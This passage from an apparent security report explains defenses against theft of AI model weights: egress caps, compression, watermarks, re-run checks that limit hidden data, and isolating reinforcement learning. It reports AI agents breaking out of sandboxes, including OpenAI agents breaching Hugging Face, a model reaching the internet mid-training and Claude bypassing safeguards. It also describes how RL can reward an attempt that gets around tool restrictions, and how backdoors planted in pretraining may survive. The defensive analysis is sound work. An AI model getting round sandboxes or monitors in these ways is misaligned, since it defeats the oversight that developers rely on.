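They also examined a defense similar to Redwood Research's proposal to shuffle a model's neurons regularly. It changes the weights of the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, without changing the model's answers. They found that a thief can cancel the changes, and they recovered a working layer of a small model with little effort. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defense might still make theft somewhat harder, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

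Brown and colleagues favor a third defense, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights on each server that encode the place and time, and can later read this watermark from a stolen copy. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second, and the watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 800 times as much training, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark also only helps to trace a theft after it has succeeded.

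### Compressing the answers

Text is much more predictable than weights, so a developer can compress the model's answers inside the data center and restore them outside. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shrinks the answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post about the same research, applies the results to weight theft.

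The method needs identical copies of a small language model on both sides of the cap. For each token of an answer, the copy inside calculates how likely that token was, and the software spends

bits = −log₂(probability)

on it. A token with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with a probability of 99% costs about 0.014 bits. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits to recover the text exactly.

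An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model compressed the text of real conversations between people and chatbots to 18% of its original size. Versions tuned to particular topics, such as programming or business, compressed it to 9%, or to 10% when software had to choose the version from the customer's prompt alone.

The best result is about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times the 0.1 bits in Greenblatt's optimistic estimate. In his example, a 100 TB model writes a short book for everyone on Earth. At 1.4 bits per token, those books would take up 140 TB, so the output would no longer be smaller than the model.

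Both copies also have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or the same chip under a different load, can round numbers differently, and a single small mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for machines that aren't closely matched.

If customers don't need the exact wording or a full explanation, the developer can save more by having the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics, this reduced the output to 3.9% of its original size, compared with 7.3% without the rewrite. The rewritten answers were about four times shorter, but the compressed size only fell by about half because the rewrite had removed the most predictable phrases, which already compress well.

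How does this compare with what a thief gains from compressing the weights? *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* assumes a 1 TB model and 1 TB of answers a day, so a thief who uses the whole cap needs one day. Compressing the answers to about 10% extends this to ten days, and rewriting them to about 20. These figures leave the weights uncompressed. If the thief shrinks the model to 144 GB and the developer shrinks its daily text to 90 GB, the theft takes

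144 / 90 = 1.6 days.

The developer is slightly better off than if neither side had compressed anything. If the developer didn't compress its answers, the thief would need only three and a half hours. But if the 0.1-bit result for Llama-3-70B turned out to give a working model, the thief would need little more than three hours even if the developer compressed its text. Compressing text also doesn't help a service that mostly sends images or video, which are already compressed.

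### A few bits from the strongest model

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much more radical way to reduce output. A weak model attempts a problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt for a strong model to answer, and then revises its answer. Only the strong model's replies count towards the cap, at one bit each. The questions can be sent in freely, or a copy of the weak model inside can generate the same ones. A typical full answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, takes about 18,000 bits before compression, compared with ten bits for the replies.

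They propose using this in layers. The strongest model would have the strictest cap and send only yes-or-no replies to a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the text that customers see. A thief who took over the gateway would get only the weaker model's weights.

The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weak model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong one. On easier benchmarks, Haiku corrected 23 to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder ones, it corrected 7 to 38%. These results make the method look better than it is, because Haiku also corrected many of its mistakes without help in a second version of the test, where it answered its own questions.

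| Benchmark | Corrected when Haiku answers its own questions | Corrected when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, geometry problems | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10.8% | 6.9% |

Opus's replies usually added only a few percentage points, and on AIME, Haiku scored higher without them. Opus also had the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't have in a real service. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems.

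*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that the method would extend the one-day theft to 250 days if it worked every time, but says it isn't ready for use. Customers would also lose much of what they pay for, since most of the strong model's ability never reaches them. The arrangement may suit a developer that would otherwise keep its strongest model entirely internal.

### Re-running a sample of answers

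*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that limits how much data a thief can hide in the wording of normal-looking answers.

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. That number comes from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence of random numbers. If the developer records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a separate trusted machine can run the model again and see which tokens the software should have picked. If a thief changes words to carry data, the tokens in the answer won't match those from the second run.

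The match is never perfect, because of the same rounding differences that interfere with text compression. The checker therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and a thief can hide data only by choosing among the accepted ones:

hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of accepted tokens).

The thief can hide one bit at a position with two accepted tokens and nothing at a position with only one. If 2% of positions have two accepted tokens and the rest have one, the thief can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token.

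Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information the output could otherwise carry, or roughly one bit in every 12 tokens. With 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, and a real thief would probably get less data out.

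A busy commercial service may not do as well, because more variation in its answers would give a thief more places to hide data. When the researchers repeated one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed on OpenAI's 4o-mini, about 5% of the points in the answers had more than one continuation. The figure was 0.2% on a Llama model that they ran themselves.

The paper gives conflicting false-alarm rates, 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. Because the check examines single tokens, an innocent answer of 500 tokens would trigger five false alarms on average at 1%, while one such answer in 20 would trigger a false alarm at 0.01%. At either rate, a single suspicious token is weak evidence, so the developer has to look for patterns across many answers from the same account or machine.

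Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues argue that the check is cheap but don't measure its full cost. Re-running a finished answer through the model is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Re-running 1% of answers would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.3% to the computing needed to generate all the answers, plus the cost of the separate machines. A small sample is enough to find a large theft. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

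The bound holds only if the checking machine and the logs are trustworthy and the thief does not know in advance which answers the machine will check. The thief also must not be able to choose the seeds, because a thief who chooses them may be able to hide data in answers that pass every test. The check does not detect data hidden in the timing of messages. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, whose prototype for checking which weights produced an output appears to have a similar purpose.

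### The 25-day theft with measured numbers

The earlier example assumed a 1 TB model, fourfold compression, a cap of 100 GB a day and a thief who can use 10% of the cap unnoticed. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Data to steal | Stolen per day | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 GB | 10 GB | 25 |
| Weights at 3.01 bits per parameter | 376 GB | 10 GB | 38 |
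| Weights at 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 10 GB | 14 |
| Weights at 0.58 bits | 73 GB | 10 GB | 7 |
| Weights at 0.1 bits (usefulness untested) | 12.5 GB | 10 GB | 1.3 |
| Answers compressed to 9%, with the cap lowered to match | 250 GB | 0.9 GB | 278 |
| Checks limit hidden data to 0.5% | 250 GB | 0.5 GB | 500 |
| Checks, and weights at 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 0.5 GB | 288 |
| Checks, and weights at 0.1 bits | 12.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 25 |

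The assumed fourfold compression is realistic, since it corresponds to 2 bits per parameter. Within the range that Brown and colleagues tested for quality, compressing the weights changes the result about fivefold. The share of the cap that a thief can use unnoticed matters more, because reducing it from 10% to 0.5% makes the theft take 20 times as long. This assumes the thief can read every customer's answers, and one who sees only a tenth of them, through their own accounts, would need ten times as long as that.

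The row for compressed answers applies only to a thief who sends raw data that looks like gibberish. A thief who disguises the data as natural text is already limited to that slower rate, because text that compresses to 9% of its size can carry hidden data equal to only about 9% of its size. Ten gigabytes a day of such text would carry roughly 0.9 GB of stolen weights, whether or not the developer compressed it. For the same reason, the gains from compressing answers and from checking them don't multiply.

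Compressing the answers is most useful against a thief who no longer tries to hide. That thief can use the whole 100 GB cap and finish in two and a half days, before staff may have time to react. Lowering the cap to 9 GB extends the theft to four weeks. A hardware cap also works when the thief has corrupted the logs or the seeds, so even a developer that checks its answers has good reason to lower the cap.

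All these figures are for a complete model. The changes from post-training can fit into a far smaller file, which a thief who already has the base model could steal much sooner.

### Imitation through outputs

A customer can also collect a model's answers and train another model to produce similar ones, which is called distillation. The weights never leave the data center, and re-running the customer's queries would reveal nothing wrong because the answers are genuine.

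An egress limit can't prevent this, because the imitator takes only what the developer has agreed to sell. A billion tokens of answers take up 2 GB, which is 2% of a 100 GB daily cap. They would cost $10,000 at the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Each of the 200,000 accounts in Brown and colleagues' scenario would need to collect only 5,000 tokens, no more than an ordinary customer might use in a day.

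It is much less clear how good the imitation would be. Brown and colleagues say that models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the original, but the research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues warn that someone with large-scale access can gradually reproduce most of a model's behavior and reduce its commercial value. Neither paper measures how closely an imitation would match a current leading model, and the cited results are too old to reassure a developer.

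Distillation calls for separate defenses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest limiting how much each customer can request, verifying the identity of heavy users and withholding token probabilities, because these would help an imitator learn faster. The SL5 draft recommends removing the model's written reasoning from outgoing answers to save bandwidth, which should also give an imitator less to learn from. These steps make imitation slower and more expensive. A developer would have to keep all of the model's answers from outsiders to rule it out, which is realistic only for a model that it uses mainly for its own research.

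## Is isolating only the last stage of training enough?

Isolating only the last stage of training is usually not enough, because a thief can take the base model from the unprotected machines and do the post-training elsewhere. A thief who has the base model can also steal the developer's post-training from the isolated stage as a file much smaller than the full weights. Isolating the last stage does protect the finished model if the developer guards the base model nearly as well, or if the post-training is expensive to repeat and its methods are secret.

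### Why a developer might isolate only the last stage

The last stage of training produces the version that customers pay for and that a thief would most want. If pretraining stays on connected machines, only the people working on post-training have to deal with code reviews and limited debugging.

The isolated part might also be small. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on final runs, which produced their released models, with their total spending on computing for research and development.

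| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates count pretraining and post-training together, and nobody seems to have published a three-way split for a leading developer. They still suggest an upper limit. If post-training took up half of every final run at OpenAI's 2024 ratio, it would use

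0.5 × 9.6% = 4.8%

of the computing for research and development.

That figure is probably too low for planning an isolated cluster, because the post-training team tries out many variants before the final run, and some of those experiments use the new base model. If a developer isolates only the final run, copies of the base model remain outside. The OpenAI estimate is also old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and the split may have changed along with the total.

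### What it costs to repeat the post-training

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published training costs for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Training R1 from its base model cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model itself, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Post-training therefore made up less than 5% of the total.

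The developer's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows where the money went. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that went straight from the base model into RL. R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and preparing examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 chip-hours:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours,

or about $2 per chip-hour. A thief with the base model would have needed those chips for less than two weeks. RAND's budget for a criminal syndicate, up to $1 million, would have covered the bill three times. The $294,000 leaves out salaries and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model, however.

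Post-training compute has since grown relative to pretraining, but by how much is unclear. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that typical reasoning stages used 10²³ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10²⁶, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The reasoning stages therefore used at most 1% as much compute as the largest runs, although this compares different models. Two tenfold increases from 1% would make RL as large as pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* described such a scenario, in which increases like the one between OpenAI's o1 and o3 would continue.

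Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more with each full generation (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*). This fits a shift of effort towards post-training but doesn't measure it. Leading developers don't appear to have published how they split compute between pre-training and post-training for any 2026 model.

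Counting operations also understates the cost of RL. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same number of operations costs more. R1's $294,000 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of post-training a current model. On RAND's scale, an ordinary state operation has $10 million and a top-priority one has $1 billion. If repeating the post-training cost $100 million, only the top-priority operation could afford it.

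### Whether a thief knows what to do

A thief also needs a recipe, meaning the tasks, scoring programs and settings that make post-training work. Finding one can cost more than using it. If a thief had to experiment in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024, repeating R1's post-training would cost

$294,000 / 0.096 ≈ $3 million.

Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of this and reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. In practice the saving seems limited. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though both can learn from the leaders.

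A thief can start with published methods for finishing a stolen base model. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, for example, so the thief can try the same procedure. Only the discoveries a developer has made since then and kept secret make the model harder to finish.

A thief with the stolen base model could also take a shortcut through the last stage of training by teaching it to imitate the finished model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own models. An imitator normally has to use a weaker base model of its own. The thief could start from the same base as the developer, which should make the imitation considerably better.

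### How much the last stage adds

The value of post-training has varied widely. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for Meta's Llama 2 models before and after training for conversation. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, but the 70-billion-parameter model's fell from 52.7% to 47.6%. The larger model's score for truthful answers rose from 44.8% to 52.8%. Post-training of that period made models more pleasant to use but did not reliably make them more capable.

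RL on problems with checkable answers does more. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calls it the real improvement of R1 over V3, DeepSeek's previous model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on six mathematics tests for small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It also tests how few numbers RL has to adjust. The method fixes a pattern of changes across the whole model in advance, and training adjusts only a few numbers that control the pattern.

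| Model | Before RL | About 200 numbers trained | 100,000 to 130,000 numbers trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| 7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| 7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

7B-Instruct reached 50.1 with only 13 trained numbers, which fit into 26 bytes. An explanation of how to solve competition problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and RL made it use that ability more often. Morris and colleagues cite earlier research that also concluded that RL generally amplifies what the base model can do.

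The evidence is weaker for the specialized mathematics model, where training 196 numbers produced only 29% of the full gain. The two Instruct models had already been post-trained before this RL began, so their starting scores aren't those of a raw base model. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Their best-known result, a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K after training 13 numbers, may overstate the gain, because their table lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model.

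These results come from small models trained briefly on mathematics, so they can't show whether months of RL at a leading developer create abilities that the base model lacks. Isolating only the last stage protects little if RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, because a thief who steals the base model can bring them out cheaply. It protects more if new abilities come from long and expensive training.

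### How few weights change

A thief who has the base and wants the developer's exact finished model needs only the weight delta, the difference between the two:

delta = finished weights − base weights.

Adding the delta to the base gives the finished model. The delta for the reference model takes up 2 TB when stored in full at 16 bits per parameter, as much as the weights themselves. It can be compressed to a much smaller size because RL leaves many stored weights unchanged.

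Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96% of the parameters had not changed. For example, 86% of parameters were the same in DeepSeek's V3 base and R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

They counted a weight as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 0.00001 after training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this tolerance can give the wrong count, because the usual 16-bit format stores small numbers in finer steps than large ones. Under its stricter comparison, 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for RL, 36% and 38%, came from small models trained for unusually long on a mixture of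 tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that RL changes more of the weights as training continues.

Rounding explains much of this. A 16-bit weight registers a change only if the change exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size, according to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. A typical RL step moves a weight by around 0.000003, so it would take

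0.00195 / 0.000003 = 650

steps in the same direction before the stored value changed. The 32-bit master copy records every step in the meantime. Short runs therefore leave most 16-bit weights alone, while long ones gradually reach more of them.

To send an exact delta, a thief can use one bit per parameter to mark which weights changed and then list the new values. If 14% of the reference model's weights changed, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for R1-Zero, the file would take up

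125 GB + 0.14 × 2,000 GB = 405 GB.

If 64% changed, as in the longest run that Zhu and colleagues examined, it would be about 1.4 TB, which saves the thief little.

The updates between one RL step and the next are much smaller. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shrank each update 60- to 101-fold without losing any information, in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. At that ratio, an update to the reference model would be 20 to 33 GB. A thief who had already stolen a recent version could therefore catch up with the latest one by sending out a small file. The tools for this already exist, and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several RL systems that send only the changed weights. Copying every update would be a poor plan, since 1,000 of them would total at least 20 TB.

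### One bit per parameter

A thief who accepts a slightly inexact copy can shrink the delta much further. The BitDelta method of Liu and colleagues records only whether each weight went up or down, together with one average size of change for each matrix (a rectangular block of weights). Suppose that four weights change like this:

| Base | Finished | Change | Stored sign | Rebuilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
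| 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 | + | 0.52 |
| −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 | − | −0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 | + | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | − | 0.78 |

The average size of the changes is 0.02, so the software either adds 0.02 to each base weight or subtracts 0.02 from it. It then fine-tunes the averages until the rebuilt model's predictions match those of the finished one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the process took about 10 minutes.

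For the reference model, the signs take up

10¹² × 1 bit / 8 = 125 GB,

one-sixteenth of the 2 TB for the full weights. The averages add almost nothing, though BitDelta leaves a small part of the model uncompressed.

The rebuilt Llama 2 70B chat model performed about as well as the original, scoring 48.8% on GSM8K against 47.6%, and 51.4% on truthfulness against 52.8%. Without the final adjustment, its scores fell to 42.4% and 41.6%. A later study, *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024), found that performance drops steeply if the averages are slightly off and that storing more bits per change improves the result.

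BitDelta tested models from 2023 and 2024, whose post-training was light by today's standards. Long RL runs may produce changes that one bit per weight captures less well. A thief could then use two or four bits per weight, for a file of 250 or 500 GB.

If the compression of Brown and colleagues worked as well on large models as on their smallest, the whole reference model would take up 144 GB, which also makes the saving look smaller. In that case, stealing the base first would mainly give the thief a better copy with less effort.

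### Adapters of a few megabytes

Some post-training produces a tiny delta from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each large one, to which their product is added. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, 8,192 numbers describe a change to all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The file containing these numbers is called an adapter.

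In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters learned mathematics through RL as well as full training did. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, such an adapter has about 3 million parameters and takes up 6 MB. At the same proportion, an adapter for the reference model would take up 750 MB.

The article explains this by how little RL teaches per attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, so the scores contained no more than

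5.3 million bits / 8 ≈ 0.66 MB

of information. A thief can't simply copy a file of that size, since turning the scores back into a model would mean repeating the training. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results but didn't test this. It also found that adapters fall behind full training when a large set of examples exceeds what they can store.

A thief usually can't convert ordinary post-training into an adapter afterwards. When Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its GSM8K score fell from 22.7% to 5.1% at rank 16, below the untuned base model's score. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from RL also have nearly full rank, so an adapter's thin matrices can't reproduce them accurately. Adapters are therefore mainly a risk for developers that use them in their own training.

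The table shows how long a thief would need to send out each file at 10 GB a day, the rate used in the earlier 25-day example.

| File for the reference model | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 200 days |
| Exact delta, 64% of weights changed | 1.4 TB | 140 days |
| Exact delta, 14% of weights changed | 405 GB | 41 days |
| One-bit delta | 125 GB | 12.5 days |
| Rank-1 adapter | 750 MB | Under 2 hours |

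### When late isolation works

A thief who wants a model as good as the finished one can choose the cheaper of two routes:

cost = the smaller of (breaking into the isolated stage) and (stealing the base + repeating the post-training).

Isolating only the last stage can't make theft cost more than stealing the base model and repeating the post-training. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into the isolated stage costs $50 million, stealing the base model $1 million and repeating the post-training $300,000. The thief can then get an equivalent model for $1.3 million, however much the developer spends on protecting the isolated stage. If the developer protects the base model so well that stealing it costs $40 million, the thief must pay $40.3 million. If repeating the post-training costs $60 million, breaking into the isolated stage becomes the cheaper route, and the thief pays $50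 million.

Protecting the base model requires protecting the late checkpoints from pretraining too. The developer can move the finished base model into the enclave, delete those checkpoints or store them in an offline vault, and give researchers outside the enclave a smaller or older model for their experiments. The pretraining cluster also needs protection, and it can have a very low limit on outgoing data.

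A stolen base model is also more dangerous than the finished model in that a thief has no refusals or other safeguards to remove, because developers add those during post-training.

Guarding the base model also protects against sabotage. If someone plants a backdoor during pretraining, the developer carries it into the isolated stage along with the weights. RL may not remove the backdoor, since RL leaves a large share of the weights unchanged.

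The other condition, costly and secret post-training, is harder to rely on. A post-training recipe is so short that a limit on outgoing data can't protect it, and if the team develops it on connected machines, a thief who takes the base model may find it on the same network. Keeping the recipe secret means isolating the team's experiments as well as the final run, so the isolated part is no longer small. Cost is a more dependable barrier than secrecy, and it rises as RL runs grow, but it only delays the best-funded states.

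The isolated stage also needs an egress limit based on the size of the delta. At 680 MB a day, stealing the compressed model would take a year, but stealing a 125 GB delta would take six months, so the developer would have to halve the limit to make that take a year too. Deleting the base from the isolated machines would make it harder to compute a delta there, but many RL methods keep a frozen copy of the starting model to stop the trained model from drifting too far from it. If the post-training uses adapters, no practical limit is low enough, and the developer has to inspect the outgoing data instead.

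## Why is large-scale reinforcement learning hard to isolate?

Large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) is hard to isolate because it connects the machines that hold the weights to machines that run the model's code, to outside content and to the many researchers who keep changing the tasks. Since October 2026, OpenAI has trained its most capable models without live internet access by giving them a stored copy of the web. But its training network still needed some outside connections that month. Limiting what a model can reach also does little to stop a thief who gets in through an employee's account.

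### One step of an RL run

An RL run repeats the same cycle many times. Suppose each step uses 500 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and an average of 20,000 tokens per attempt.

1. The training software sends the tasks to the inference fleet, a group of machines that run copies of the current model.
2. The fleet generates the rollouts. When the model needs a tool, it writes a command as text, such as a search query or a few lines of code. A separate program runs the command in a sandbox (a confined environment for untrusted code) and returns the result, and the model continues from there.
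3. A grader scores each attempt. It can be a program that tests the model's code or another model that judges a written answer.
4. The training machines use the scores to compute a gradient and adjust the weights.
5. They send the new weights to the inference fleet, and the next step begins.

Training a model to use tools can involve many sandboxes. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that OpenAI staff said they could train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. They give the model tools without telling it when to use them, and can train it on any task whose result they can grade.

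In one common method, the software compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = score − average score for that task.

The update makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, and it does so by getting around a restriction on its tools. It scores 1 and the average is 0.06, so its advantage is 0.94, while the failed attempts get −0.06. The update then trains the model to get around restrictions. A gap in the sandbox can therefore make the model itself more dangerous, even if that attempt harms nobody. Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward this behavior, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

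### How much of the computing goes into rollouts

Rollouts probably take up at least half of the computing in a typical RL run. Count the work of re-running a finished attempt through the model as one unit. Computing a gradient takes about three units, because the software also has to work backwards through the model, which takes about twice as long. Generating the attempt takes 3 to 10 units, if the range given earlier for re-running customers' answers applies here too. The share for rollouts is then between

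3 / (3 + 3) = 50% and 10 / (10 + 3) ≈ 77%.

Discarded attempts raise the share. If all 16 attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If this happens with half the tasks and the software skips those attempts in the update, the range rises to 67 to 87%. These are rough estimates, and the real figure depends on the chips, the length of the attempts and how long the model waits for its tools.

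A developer that isolated only the machines computing the updates would therefore leave most of the work and complete copies of the weights outside.

### Moving new weights to the fleet

The inference fleet needs new weights after every step or every few steps. The table shows how long one transfer takes for the reference model. The smaller file size assumes the strongest lossless compression that Hu and colleagues achieved for updates between RL steps.

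| Connection speed | Full weights, 2 TB | Compressed update, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB per second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 GB per second | 33 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Inside a data center, many machines can each send a different part of the model. A hundred machines each sending 10 GB per second would transfer the full 2 TB in two seconds, so the transfer doesn't have to delay training.

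Between two separately protected areas, the problem is the total volume. If a step takes 10 minutes, there are 144 a day, and the updates add up to

144 × 2 TB = 288 TB

uncompressed, or 2.9 TB compressed. Even the compressed updates are larger than the whole model, so no egress limit on this link could both protect the weights and let training continue at that pace. The inference fleet and the training machines have to sit behind the same boundary. Carrying updates on encrypted drives once a day would be far too slow, since 1,000 steps would take almost three years. Thiergart and colleagues' idea of daily gradient exchanges avoids this by letting each site train by itself in between.

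The link between the inference fleet and the sandboxes is much easier to limit. The rollouts in the example contain 160 million tokens per step, or 320 MB of text. If a tenth of that is tool commands, the sandboxes need only 32 MB per step, or 4.6 GB a day. If the link were capped at 4.6 GB a day, a thief using its full capacity would need 217 days to send out the 1 TB version of the reference model, or 54 days with fourfold compression.

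An RL system can thus keep its weights on one side of a boundary and its tools on the other, much as the SL5 Task Force proposes for models that write experiments. The tools' results still have to cross to the side with the weights, and they may contain malicious data. OpenAI's rules from August 2026 therefore require strong isolation both for code that a model writes and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.

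### The other connections

An RL system depends on many other services and people. Most of these dependencies have an offline substitute, but each substitute is another system to run and protect.

| Connection | What passes through it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Web content | Searches, pages, actions on websites | A stored copy and simulated applications |
| Package servers | Software that tasks install | An internal copy of the packages |
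| Suppliers of environments | New tasks, graders and corrections | Screened deliveries |
| Model graders | Attempts going in, scores coming back | Graders inside the boundary |
| Logging and metrics | Transcripts and measurements | Internal servers, perhaps with a one-way link out |
| Authentication | Checks on who may start or change a job | A separate login service |
| Other data centers | New weights or gradients | One site, or encrypted drives |
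| Researchers' computers | New code, changes to tasks, debugging | Terminals in secured offices |

With an internal package server, sandboxes don't need to download software from the internet, but they all depend on that server. OpenAI reported that agents' activity in its cybersecurity evaluations had disrupted one such server so badly by July 4 that it went down. The company later rebuilt it.

Graders create a similar dependence. A developer that uses another company's model as a grader sends that company the full contents of every attempt. Running the grader internally avoids this but takes up chips that could generate rollouts.

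The researchers are the hardest to replace. They need to edit training tasks quickly because a faulty grader can reward the wrong behavior from the first step. If 1,000 researchers each change one environment a day and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers have 250 hours of work every day. Automated tests can do some of this work, but an attacker who learns what the tests check for can write a malicious change that passes them.

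### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's restrictions began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On July 20 it shut down the service it used in training to run programs in separate containers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most capable models from generating outputs in research clusters if a run could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet.

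According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

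OpenAI redesigned the network so that taking over one program or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced employees' permanent access rights. The strictest rules applied to Astra, an upcoming model with possibly critical hacking abilities, and to other cybersecurity work. On August 18, OpenAI had yet to move many Astra jobs to the new environments and was giving priority to safety research.

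The second pause followed the lapse on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* recounts that the model had to identify the author of a blog post, and that it got limited internet access after its search tool had returned nothing useful. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person soon began to review the case. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the lapse to September 2, but OpenAI's own statement gives September 20.)

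OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. On September 29 it published guidelines for RL, which recommend testing every service a model can access during training, including the stored copy of the web, by attacking it. The guidelines also recommend keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI resumed RL on its most capable models on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

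The company has since made it easier to stop a run. The Chinese news site IThome reports that its "Control Room" can halt further outputs from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. The switch is built into the inference system, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own.

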